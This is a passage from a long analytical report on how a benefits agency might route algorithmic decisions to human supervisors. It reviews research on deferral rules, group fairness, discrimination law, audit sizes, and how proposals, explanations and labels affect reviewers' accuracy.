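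The system, FALCON, bases its decisions on both the case and the number of reviews so far. It learns by trial and error over simulated sessions of 100 or 200 cases, with limits on the share of cases that goes to the person. Mou and colleagues track the expert's accuracy over time without assuming a particular curve, but in their experiments that accuracy changes at the same rate however many cases the system sends the expert.

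Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy across all possible divisions of work between the person and the AI. On a collection of photographs in 100 classes, FALCON averaged 74.0%, compared with 71.0% for the best existing method. It led by 0.9 to 1.5 points on three other image collections. When the researchers trained every method for a particular pattern of fatigue, FALCON led by 5 points if the simulated person tired quickly but by only 0.8 if they stayed accurate. A benefits agency would therefore gain little from the method unless its supervisors tire.

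The researchers simulated all of the human answers. One test used a curve from a study in which radiologists' detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, and FALCON again did best. But the much larger study of English breast screening, described earlier, found no such fall. FALCON also assumes that every case is equally tiring and that people do not recover during a session. An agency whose staff can take breaks may find it easier to offer breaks than to model how people tire without them.

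### A trial with real radiologists

None of these experiments used a deferral rule to set real people's workload. The best evidence from practice comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, 2026). In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. For women screened with AI, a system estimated the risk of cancer, and that score determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI and 52,872 to standard screening, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

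In a mammography trial, radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% in the standard group (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). In both groups, radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Doctors later found cancer between screenings in 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the standard group, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). This met the trial's goal of showing that the AI group would not do worse on this measure.

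Interim results had already shown a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. Radiologists did roughly 112 readings for every 100 women instead of 200, so most women had only one reader. The hospitals reserved second readings for the examinations where they were most likely to help.

The AI also helped radiologists detect cancers in the images, so better use of time does not explain the whole result. The trial cannot separate this help from the effect of changing the number of readers. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, whereas the benefits agency has time to review only one application in ten.

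The trial tested a way of using expert time, not whether it reduces group bias. A hospital could detect more cancers with fewer readings even if its AI underestimated the risk for one group of women and sent too few of them to a second reader.

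## Which groups get the supervisor's attention

A deferral rule can help groups unequally even if it applies the same threshold to everyone. Suppose the benefits agency sends supervisors the 10,000 applications with the lowest confidence, which contain half of the algorithm's 5,200 wrong decisions. Those 2,600 errors include 1,920 (60%) of the 3,200 errors in group A but only 680 (34%) of the 2,000 in group B, the applicants who have worked abroad. With d = 0.6, and ignoring harmful overrides, supervisors correct 1,152 errors in group A and 408 in group B.

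| | Group A errors | Group B errors | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 4% | 10% | 6 | 2.5 |
| One threshold for everyone | 2.56% | 7.96% | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Same number of errors reviewed, but half of each group's | 2.8% | 7% | 4.2 | 2.5 |

Review has reduced wrong decisions in both groups and narrowed the gap between their error rates from 6 percentage points to 5.4. But an applicant in group B is now 3.1 times as likely as one in group A to get a wrong decision, up from 2.5 times, because group B's error rate has fallen proportionally less. Much of that shortfall comes from the 950 wrongful refusals of applicants who have worked only abroad, which the algorithm makes with too much confidence to trigger a review. Supervisors see 65% of group B's other errors.

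If 7,200 of the deferred files come from group A and 2,800 from group B, the rule defers 9% of group A's files and 14% of group B's. Group B seems to get more attention, yet supervisors see a smaller share of its errors, which the agency would miss if it only counted files.

Deferral rates from real data are similarly hard to interpret. In Mitton and colleagues' test on maths questions, a single threshold deferred 19 to 22% of predictions for pupils of each gender. By school year, it deferred 15 to 18% for younger pupils and 22 to 29% for older ones. They think the older pupils' questions were harder and do not consider the difference unfair. The rates alone are not enough to judge whether it is fair, because they do not show what share of each group's errors a teacher would see.

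### Why the worst-served group can gain least

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested ordinary models on five image and text datasets, letting them decide only the cases where their confidence was above a threshold. As the models decided fewer cases, their average accuracy on those cases rose in all five datasets. For the worst-served group, accuracy rose slowly in one dataset, fell in another, and both rose and fell in the other three.

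The slow rise came in a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another. When the model decided only half the cases, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. The fall came in a test of recognising hair colour in photographs.

The groups are not always demographic. Each consists of cases that share a correct answer and a feature that often occurs with that answer or a different one. For example, doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model that reads X-rays may learn to look for the tube. It would then miss patients with fluid but no tube, who may still be waiting for a diagnosis.

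Lenders and colleagues found a similar pattern by race and sex in American income data. Deferring uncertain cases made the algorithm less likely, in the cases it still decided, to misclassify high-earning white men as low earners, but more likely to misclassify high earners in the other groups.

To explain such results, Jones and colleagues give each decision a margin. The size of the margin is the model's confidence, and its sign is positive for a right decision and negative for a wrong one. If p is the stated chance of being right, they define confidence as

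½ · ln(p / (1 − p))

which is 0 when p is 50% and 1 when p is about 88%. With a threshold τ, the model defers every case with a margin between −τ and τ. Its accuracy on the rest is

share of margins above τ / (share above τ + share below −τ)

Raising the threshold therefore removes the middle of the distribution and leaves the two tails. The table shows three imaginary groups whose margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 but different centres.

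| Centre of the group's margins | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy with a threshold of 1 | Share of cases decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 93% | 99% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 82% | 38% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

In the last group, more than half of the decisions are wrong, and the wrong ones tend to be more confident. Deferral removes a larger share of the right decisions than of the wrong ones, so accuracy falls. Jones and colleagues prove that, for symmetrical distributions that meet a condition on their shape, raising the threshold never lowers accuracy that starts at 50% or more, and never raises accuracy that starts below 50%. Some of the real distributions were lopsided, and the proof does not cover the cases where accuracy first rose and then fell.

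Accuracy improves for the middle group, but the ratio of its error rate to the first group's rises from 4.6 before deferral to about 20 afterwards. Jones and colleagues compared their models with a hypothetical rule that keeps the same numbers of right and wrong decisions but spreads them evenly across groups, as in the last row of the first table. The real models did substantially worse than this rule for the worst-served group.

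The agency may still be exposed to the worst of these effects. The algorithm is 90% accurate for Group B overall, but it is right about only 5% of the applicants who have worked only abroad. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) criticises existing deferral methods for checking only broad groups, which leaves differences between smaller ones unaddressed.

Jones and colleagues address this by making the algorithm more equal before it defers any cases. They retrained their models to reduce the loss for whichever group was doing worst. Accuracy for that group then rose consistently as the models decided fewer cases, almost as fast as under the even rule. The training requires knowing which groups people in past cases belonged to, but not the groups of new applicants. It also requires correct labels, which the agency may not have.

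### Deferring cases to make error rates equal

Another approach is to choose the deferred cases so that the algorithm's remaining decisions have equal error rates across groups. In *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2019) consider four measures. For the agency, these would be the share of eligible people it refuses, the share of ineligible people it approves, the share of approved people who are eligible, and the share of refused people who are ineligible.

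Earlier researchers had proved that an algorithm with incomplete information generally cannot equalise all four measures across groups with different rates of eligibility. Canetti and colleagues partly avoid this limit by letting the algorithm defer some cases and comparing the groups only on the cases it decides.

Their method makes the distribution of scores the same in both groups. Suppose the agency's algorithm gives only three scores, and each group has 100 applicants:

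| Chance of being eligible | Group A | Group B | Algorithm decides, in each group | Supervisor decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 from group B |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | None |
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 20 from group A |

The system picks the deferred applicants at random from those with the same score. The 80 people left in each group have identical scores, so any rule that ignores group membership will give both groups equal results on all four measures, but only if a score of 0.1 means the same chance of eligibility in both.

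The supervisors spend their time on confident cases, whereas Chow's rule would send them the uncertain ones. If the scores are accurate, the 40 deferred files contain about four wrong decisions, while the 40 uncertain files that the algorithm keeps contain about 20. However, the supervisors review half of group B's confident refusals, which could expose errors that the scores do not reflect.

Canetti and colleagues tested their methods on COMPAS risk scores for 5,278 Black and white defendants in Florida. Equalising all four measures required deferring about 25% of defendants when the system deferred equal shares of both groups or only white defendants, and about 36% when it deferred only Black defendants. The agency can review just 10% of its applications.

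A less demanding method uses two thresholds for each group and defers the cases between them. It made high-risk predictions about equally reliable across groups, and did the same for low-risk predictions, while deferring less than 20% of cases. But its thresholds were much stricter for Black defendants.

In both methods, the equality covers only the algorithm's decisions. Researchers behind the approach explain in The Conversation that it "concentrates" bias in a smaller set of decisions made by people rather than eliminating it. Madras and colleagues' fairness term, by contrast, also counts the supervisor's errors.

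### Setting a review rate for each group

An agency with a fixed budget may prefer to choose the review rates itself. Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, describe a method that takes an existing algorithm and a chosen deferral rate for each group. It looks for the most accurate decisions that satisfy those rates and give each group the same share of favourable outcomes among the cases the algorithm decides. Each group gets its own decision threshold and band of deferred scores.

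Tests of the method used American income records and German credit records, with sex as the protected characteristic, and deferred 1 to 20% of cases. On the income data, deferring a moderate share of cases made the algorithm at least as accurate for each sex as the original and gave men and women nearly equal rates of favourable outcomes. On the credit data, deferring 1% was enough to maintain accuracy and make those rates much more equal, though results varied more because the dataset had only 1,000 records.

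The adjustment needs a sample of files from each group, but it doesn't need to know the correct decision for each file. It would therefore achieve the chosen rates even if the agency's records were biased, although the algorithm might still approve the wrong people. Equal approval rates can also be the wrong goal. If 60% of group A and 70% of group B were eligible, equal rates would require mistakes. Schreuder and Chzhen also assume that people handle the deferred cases accurately and fairly, and they warn users not to overlook this assumption.

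A simpler option is to reserve some reviews for each group. In this example, an equal review rate of 10% would hurt group B by cutting its reviews from 2,800 to 2,000. Raising group B's quota could help, but the effect on total errors found depends on what the extra files contain. If the agency moves 1,000 reviews from group A to group B, and the group A files it gives up contain 120 errors, the extra group B files must contain at least 120 errors to make up for them.

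| Use of the 1,000 reviews | Group A errors | Group B errors | Gap (points) | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, no transfer | 2.56% | 7.96% | 5.4 | 3,640 |
| Extra group B files contain 80 errors | 2.65% | 7.72% | 5.07 | 3,664 |
| Extra group B files contain 200 errors | 2.65% | 7.36% | 4.71 | 3,592 |

If confidence scores are equally reliable for both groups, the transfer narrows the gap but leaves more people with wrong decisions. If the algorithm is overconfident about group B, the transfer can reduce both the gap and the number of wrong decisions, and a separate threshold for group B would correct for the overconfidence. Deferring every group B file with a stated chance of error of 9.5% or more would include all 1,000 applicants who have worked only abroad. The agency's random reviews could show how much a separate threshold would help.

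*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) raises the usual objection to separate thresholds, that people with the same score receive different treatment. This objection is strongest when a score means the same thing in both groups. Separate thresholds also require the agency to know each applicant's group when it decides whether to defer the case, and *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) points out that this information is not always available.

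Making a procedure equal across groups can even make its results less equal. Conformal prediction guarantees its hit rate only on average, so a natural correction is to guarantee the same rate for every group. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested this correction in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, using randomised experiments on three tasks. Some participants worked without help, while others saw conformal sets that guaranteed either the same hit rate for every group or only an overall average.

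The lists improved people's accuracy more for some groups of cases than for others, and equalizing the hit rates widened the gap. To reach the same rate for every group, the system had to show longer lists for the harder groups and shorter lists, which were more useful, for the easier ones. Cresswell and colleagues recommend making the lists similar in length across groups instead.

### Group thresholds and discrimination law

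Using group membership to decide who gets a review can create legal problems. Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, and organisations cannot justify it except in narrow cases. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) warn that explicitly taking groups into account may count as direct discrimination. Yet a 2026 revision of the paper lists group-specific thresholds among the less discriminatory alternatives organisations should consider.

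A British benefits agency would probably face less legal risk with a rule about work abroad than with one about nationality. Sargeant and colleagues explain that UK law has generally treated a criterion as a stand-in for a protected characteristic only when there is an "exact correspondence" between the two, and people of any nationality can have worked abroad.

Keeping one threshold for everyone does not remove the legal risk. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the organisation cannot show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Public authorities also have a duty to consider equality before and while using a system. In the *Bridges* case, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software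 was biased, and the ruling did not depend on proof that it was.

### When review is a burden

Deferral affects applicants whatever the supervisor decides. A supervisor may read a payslip that the software could not, or ask for a missing document. But Canetti and colleagues point out that deferral can also keep a defendant in jail until another hearing, expose a patient to invasive tests, or subject someone to the stigma of an investigation. A delayed loan may hurt poorer applicants most, even those very likely to repay.

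Whether review helps someone claiming a benefit depends on what the algorithm would have decided. Review can help an eligible person whom the algorithm would refuse. An eligible person whom it would approve has little to gain and may lose several weeks' income while waiting, or lose the benefit if the supervisor makes a mistake. The agency should therefore count deferrals separately for proposed approvals and proposed refusals.

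More review could increase group B's errors if supervisors had the weaker rates from the earlier example (d = 0.4, h = 0.05). Of the 1,000 extra files, 80 contain wrong decisions. Supervisors would correct 32 of these but spoil 46 correct decisions. A quota meant to help group B would therefore leave it with 14 more errors and longer waits.

Organisations could also exploit deferral. Rabanser and Papernot warn of "strategic abstention", in which an institution claims uncertainty as an excuse to defer people it would rather not serve. For example, a lender could leave such applicants in a slow queue without formally refusing them.

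### Withholding a prediction or adding a warning

Sargeant and colleagues compare two ways of handling uncertainty when a person makes every decision with an algorithm's help. Under selective abstention, the system hides any prediction that is too uncertain, and the person decides unaided. Under selective friction, the person always sees the prediction, but an uncertain one comes with a warning, such as a yellow flag, meant to make them slow down and think. The revised paper works through examples from lending and criminal justice but reports no experiments.

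They argue for friction because an uncertain prediction may still be useful, and because hiding it creates two different decision processes. If the algorithm has less data about a minority group, members of that group will more often face a slower decision that depends on which official they get. With friction, everyone gets a decision from a person who has seen the algorithm's prediction.

A warning can still do harm. Sargeant and colleagues worry most about cases where the algorithm leans towards approving a loan, but the lender sees the warning and refuses the loan out of prejudice or distrust of uncertain predictions. The lender could also approve an applicant whom the algorithm wrongly rated as a bad risk, but the researchers doubt that this happens often enough to help under-represented groups overall. They base that doubt on research by Angelova and colleagues, which studied bail judges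 rather than lenders.

Written warnings may not help much in court either. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS at sentencing if five warnings accompanied the report, including one about possible racial disparities. Sargeant and colleagues cite legal criticism that such warnings are unlikely to make judges sceptical, because judges have few ways to evaluate the tool and the score influences them once they have seen it.

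The legal case for friction depends mainly on proportionality. An organisation that hides uncertain predictions that disproportionately concern a protected group would need evidence that people make fewer mistakes without seeing them, and would have to explain why better calibration or a warning would not be enough. Friction is easier to defend because it does not send anyone into a separate process, but it could still be unlawful if the flags led officials to override predictions in ways that disadvantaged a protected group.

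Adding a person to the process may free an organisation from the safeguards for automated decisions in UK data protection law, but that person's biased overrides may increase the risk of indirect discrimination.

The agency faces a similar choice with every file it defers, because it can show supervisors the algorithm's proposal or hide it. If the proposal has a 30% chance of being wrong, then with d = 0.6 and h = 0.02, supervisors who see it will make the wrong decision 13.4% of the time. Hiding it improves accuracy only if they would be wrong less often on their own. The better option may differ between groups A and B, so the agency would have to test both options on files from each group.

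## How the case is put to the supervisor

Once a system has chosen a case for review, the agency must decide what the supervisor sees on screen. It can show or hide the algorithm's proposal, reveal it before or after the supervisor has formed a view, and add an explanation or a label identifying who or what produced the proposal. These choices affect the detection rate (d), the harmful override rate (h) and the minutes a review takes. Many of these choices move d and h in the same direction, as training supervisors to be more suspicious does.

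### Showing or hiding the proposal

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), Bondi, Koster and colleagues tested what to tell people about a case that an AI has deferred to them. They asked 198 people recruited online to judge whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The researchers chose 80 photographs that an AI had deferred, half of which it had predicted correctly. Each photograph came with the AI's prediction, a note that the AI had deferred, both, or neither.

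People were right 61.9% of the time when they saw only the note about deferral, compared with 58.4% when they saw neither the note nor the prediction. Bondi and colleagues think the note made people concentrate harder because it implied that the picture was difficult, though they did not measure how long people took. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy across all the photographs from 60.2% to 57.8%.

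The prediction did harm because people and the AI tended to find the same pictures hard. When the AI was right, most people already agreed with it, so its prediction could add little. Without the note about deferral, showing a correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, while showing a wrong one lowered it by 8.7 points, so h fell by about 5 points and d by about 9.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how many of the proposals are wrong. With these figures, the gain and the loss balance when about 37% are wrong, but in the benefits agency's targeted queue only 26% are. If the same effects applied there, hiding the proposal would let supervisors correct about 226 more wrong decisions in 10,000 files, but they would also change about 377 more correct decisions to wrong ones. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results carry over to other tasks and levels of expertise,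 so the agency would have to measure the effects on its own files. The note about deferral is a safer choice, because it adds only one line of text and also helped two experts who tried the task.

Even experienced people can do a poor job of combining an algorithm's answer with their own. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as statistically independent of what they already knew.

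A benefits supervisor who doubts an applicant because of a gap in their employment record might take the algorithm's low score as further evidence against them. If the score is based on the same gap, the supervisor has counted it twice. Agarwal and colleagues conclude in the 2023 version of their paper that, unless people can correct such mistakes, it is best to give each case to either a person or the AI, and rarely to a person with AI help. For a file deferred to the supervisor, that would mean hiding the algorithm's proposal.

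### Showing it only when it is likely to help

The agency does not need the same policy for every file. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2023) trained a system to decide when advice would be useful. In their experiment, 1,096 online participants each estimated how likely 50 American defendants were to break the terms of their pretrial release. In most conditions, participants made an estimate first and could revise it if the system then showed them an algorithm's estimate.

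The researchers trained the system on 6,250 earlier predictions to recognise when the algorithm was likely to be more accurate than the person. It showed advice for 37% of the defendants and made the right choice about whether to show it 74% of the time. The table gives average scores. Each prediction's score is 1 minus the size of its error, so a perfect prediction scores 1.

| When participants saw the algorithm's estimate | Average score |
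|---|---|
| Never | 0.560 |
| Always, after their own estimate | 0.578 |
| For randomly chosen defendants | 0.578 |
| When the trained system expected it to help | 0.622 |
| Only when it really was more accurate | 0.653 |

The algorithm alone scored 0.603. On a second measure, which penalises large errors more heavily, the trained system again beat constant advice, but the algorithm alone beat both.

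People also paid more attention to advice when they received it less often. When their own estimate differed from the algorithm's, they adopted the algorithm's exact estimate 74% of the time with the trained system and 31% of the time with constant advice. Better-chosen advice could explain part of this difference, but among participants who received advice at random, those who happened to see less of it also followed it more.

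The effect on fairness was mixed. With the trained system, people wrongly rated 23% of the defendants who kept to their terms as high-risk, compared with 38% under constant advice, but they missed 51% of those who broke their terms, compared with 42%. Noti and Chen also measured how much harsher the errors were for Black defendants than for white ones. This disparity was 0.145 with the trained system, 0.152 with constant advice and 0.094 with no advice. It was largest for the algorithm alone, so advice made people more accurate but also passed on some of the algorithm's bias.

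Supervisors who consider themselves experts may welcome a system that sometimes withholds advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave people AI help with personal finance decisions. For some participants, the AI withheld advice on a random subset of decisions. This raised acceptance of the remaining advice among people who thought they knew a lot about finance, apparently because they spent less effort reconciling it with their own views. It tended to lower acceptance among people who were less confident in their knowledge.

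All the advice in that experiment was sound, so greater acceptance was an improvement. At a benefits agency, where some proposals are wrong, greater acceptance could reduce d as well as h.

Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, give a general rule for deciding when to show advice or other supporting information. Let r₀ be the chance that a person gets a particular case wrong without the information, and r₁ the chance with it. The value of showing it is

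r₀ − r₁

and the system should show it where this value is positive and largest, up to whatever limit the organisation sets. In the earlier example, supervisors who see the proposal err 13.4% of the time. If they would err 20% of the time unaided, showing it prevents 6.6 errors per 100 such files. If they would err only 10% of the time, it adds 3.4.

As with choosing cases for review, the agency cannot decide this from the algorithm's confidence alone. To estimate r₀ and r₁, it would have some supervisors decide a sample of files with the proposal and others decide the same files without it.

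Giacchetta and colleagues first applied the rule to recorded human decisions. On a task of spotting fraudulent emails, showing advice every time lowered people's accuracy from about 79% to 76%. Showing it for up to 30% of emails, chosen by the rule, brought accuracy to about 81%.

They then ran two studies, with 545 participants in total, comparing the rule with letting people choose when to ask for help. The rule did better on blurred or noisy pictures, with 80% accuracy against 77%, but there was no significant difference on emails. People followed the email advice 96% of the time when they had asked for it and 85% when they had not, which may explain why the rule brought no benefit there. A "show proposal" button would therefore be a reasonable alternative for the agency, although it relies on supervisors to recognise when they need help.

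### Judging before seeing the proposal

A system can also make supervisors record their own decision before it shows them the proposal. People who have already examined the evidence should be less likely to adopt a wrong answer, which would raise d.

Several earlier experiments supported this idea. Noti and Chen cite a 2019 study by Green and Chen in which people made their best predictions about defendants when they judged first. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) describes that improvement as marginal. It also cites one experiment in which judging first reduced reliance on wrong advice and another in which the order made no difference. All of these studies used lay participants.

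Fogliato and colleagues ran an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who judged before seeing the AI's answer agreed with it less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They rarely changed their first diagnosis, and when they disagreed with the AI they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Judging first therefore seems to raise h as well as d. It did not lengthen the task, perhaps because the radiologists spent so little effort reconsidering.

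A trial published in November 2026 gave a less favourable result. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Half saw the AI's recommendation before hearing each recording, and half gave their own answer first and could then revise it. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, then lowered its accuracy with each block of ten recordings, from 90% in the first to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

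Participants' final answers became less accurate as the AI did, from 81% correct in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so the share of correct answers there is also the rate at which participants detected the AI's errors. That rate was 65% for those who saw the AI's recommendation before judging and 52% for those who judged before seeing it, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. Across all four blocks, the two groups did about equally well.

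The people who judged first stayed about as accurate in their initial answers about heart murmurs, but in the later blocks they abandoned too many correct answers after seeing the AI's. Their confidence in their own judgment fell faster than their trust in the AI. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable.

The radiologists hardly revised their first answers, but the participants in the heart-sound trial revised theirs too readily. This may be because the claim of 96% accuracy led them to blame themselves when they disagreed with the AI. Inexperience is a less likely explanation, because adjusting for work experience and self-rated skill did not change the results. The trial was small, and the AI always deteriorated in the same order. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, so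 they cannot tell how much of the result came from the mismatch. Schlicker and colleagues showed that judging first is an unreliable safeguard, but not that it generally does harm.

The benefits agency could make a similar mistake with accuracy figures. Its algorithm is correct on 94.8% of all applications, but on only 74% of those in the targeted queue. A supervisor who hears only the first figure will trust the proposals too much. The agency could more accurately say, "In files like this, the algorithm is wrong about one time in four," though none of these experiments tested such a message.

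### Explanations

Explaining an algorithm's proposal to supervisors may not help them find its mistakes. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulation by conversational AI, cites evidence that explanations can make people more likely to accept a recommendation even when it is wrong. It also describes five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out from scratch.

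The explanation "Refused because of insufficient work history" fails that test because the supervisor would have to go through the whole file to check it. The supervisor could check "The register shows no work since March 2024, and the applicant's payslips are on page 6" in a minute or two. A useful explanation could therefore save time and raise d, while one that is only plausible might lower d.

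A fairness explanation tells people how the algorithm treats different groups. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested one with 48 American volunteers who decided whether to grant parole to fictional candidates based on real court records. The researchers assigned the same criminal histories to Black and white candidates of both sexes, so any difference in treatment would come from the participants. Each person decided some cases alone, some with AI advice, and some with AI advice and a chart showing how biased the AI was and in which direction. The advice was right half the time, and the researchers generated the charts from random numbers.

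On average, a participant's accuracy differed between Black and white candidates by 26.6 percentage points when the participant decided alone, 16.7 with advice, and 11.1 with advice and the chart. Daish and colleagues conclude that fairness explanations made decisions fairer. But participants made eight decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart, and the researchers counted differences in either direction as bias. Chance produces larger differences when there are fewer decisions. An unbiased person who is right 60% of the time for both groups would show an average difference of about 27 points over eight decisions, 19 points over 16 decisions and 14 points over 32.

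Chance alone could therefore account for the whole improvement. Daish and colleagues report a simulation in which the unequal numbers of decisions had no significant effect, but that result is hard to reconcile with this calculation. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60% in all three conditions, and participants found the version with the chart harder to use. The experiment does not show whether fairness explanations work. The European Commission's hiring and lending experiment gives further reason for doubt, because professionals in it followed a discriminatory AI despite a warning.

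A supervisor also needs to know what a general warning implies for the file they are reviewing. If the chart warns only of bias against migrants, a supervisor might approve more of them without looking harder at the evidence, which would raise both d and h for wrongful refusals. With the more specific note about work abroad suggested earlier, the supervisor would know which document could settle the matter.

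### The label on the proposal

People may treat the same proposal differently depending on who they think made it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The work came with a list showing which of its five answers were right, so the teachers could see that it deserved an 8 in one version and a 2 in the other. The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that the mark came from a colleague, and told the rest that it came from an AI.

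When the suggested mark was too low, teachers who thought it came from an AI corrected it less, and their final marks were 22% further from the fair one after adjustment for differences between the teachers. When the suggested mark was too high, the label made no significant difference. Teachers who rated the grader as more competent tended to correct the low marks less, but they gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so they may partly have been justifying their choice.

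A wrongful refusal resembles the harsh mark because the system gives someone less than they deserve in both cases. If benefits supervisors react as the teachers did, an "AI recommendation" label would lower d for the mistakes that fall most heavily on applicants who have worked abroad. The agency cannot honestly attribute the proposal to a colleague, but it could withhold the proposal, or measure d separately for refusals and approvals to find out whether it has this problem.

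Removing the AI label would not have solved the teachers' problem either. When they believed a colleague had given the harsh mark, their own marks were still 1.4 points from the fair one on average, nearly half of the original three-point error, even though they had a checklist and only one piece of work to review.

### Requests that take little time to answer

A supervisor can answer some requests much faster than others. "Please review this application" requires a full examination, but "Do these payslips show at least six months of work?" may need only a few minutes. The evidence is stronger for some features of a good request than for others.

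| Feature | Example at the benefits agency | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One specific question | "Do these payslips show six months of work?" | None of these studies compared it with a general request |
| The relevant evidence | The payslips open beside the question | Tested indirectly: explanations helped when checking was easier than solving |
| Information the algorithm lacked | Foreign payslips that the software could not read | Tested with radiologists, whose performance improved |
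| Authority to disagree | The supervisor can override without a manager's approval | Argued for, but not tested as a separate change |

A specific question saves time but can lead the supervisor to miss other mistakes. A supervisor who looks only at the payslips will not notice that the algorithm has misread the rent. Suppose the agency's questions halve the average review to 7.5 minutes, so supervisors can handle 20,000 files instead of 10,000. On the imaginary curve from earlier, those files contain about 3,380 wrong decisions instead of 2,600. If h stays at 0.02, the shorter reviews remove more errors overall as long as d, which is 0.6 for a full review, stays above about 0.52. The agency could check whether it does by also giving a random sample of the files a full review.

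Of the four features, providing information the algorithm lacked has the strongest support. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists performed better when given contextual information that the AI did not have, but not when given the AI's predictions. However, the study of bail judges described earlier suggests that not everyone uses such information well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that including this information in a statistical model improved predictions of the better judges' decisions but worsened predictions of the weaker judges'.

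Authority is harder to study because it depends on the whole organisation. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, who argue that clinicians need knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. A supervisor with formal authority to challenge the system may still find it easier to agree with its output if only overrides require a written reason.

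The agency could ask for a one-line reason in both cases. If this added 30 seconds to each confirmation, it would take about 70 hours a year across the 10,000 targeted files, or 3% of the review budget. The agency would have to test whether supervisors then corrected more wrong decisions or just learned to type the same line each time.

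## Getting more from each answer: audits, retraining and human feedback

A supervisor who spends 15 minutes on a benefit application settles one case. Storing the answer also lets the agency use it to estimate how often the algorithm is wrong, retrain the algorithm and check on other supervisors. But cases that suit one purpose can be misleading for another. An auditor who looked only at the targeted queue, which is a good place to find errors, would overstate the algorithm's error rate fivefold.

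### How many reviews an audit takes

To estimate an error rate e to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about

n = 1.96² × e(1 − e) / m²

randomly chosen reviews. For a 10% error rate and a margin of 3 percentage points, that is 384 reviews, or 96 hours of work.

Group B has this error rate but makes up only 20% of applicants. If the agency draws files from all applications, it needs about 1,920 to get 384 from group B. If it knows beforehand who belongs to group B, it can draw only the 384 files from that group and save 384 hours.

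| What the agency wants to estimate | Reviews | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Group B's error rate to within 3 points, drawing from everyone | 1,920 | 480 |
| Group B's error rate to within 3 points, drawing from group B | 384 | 96 |
| The group gap to within 3.6 points | 768 | 192 |
| The group gap to within 1 point | 9,870 | 2,470 |

The last two rows assume equal samples from both groups. An audit of 768 files could confirm that the 6-point gap exists, but not that a new deferral rule had narrowed it to 5.4 points. Even the audit in the last row, which uses almost the whole year's review budget, would leave that in doubt.

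The formula also assumes that auditors are always right. If they check the algorithm's proposals as supervisors do, with d = 0.6 and h = 0.02, they will report an error rate of

e·d + (1 − e)·h

which is 7.8% for group B and 4.3% for group A. The reported gap is then 3.5 points instead of 6. An agency that knows d and h can work backwards, by subtracting h from the reported rate and dividing by d − h. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a similar approach when one AI model grades another's answers, building the grader's rates of true and false positives into the estimate. The correction makes the result less precise. To estimate group B's error rate to within 3 points, the agency would need about 910 reviews instead of 384, even if it knew d and h exactly.

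### Letting predictions do some of the work

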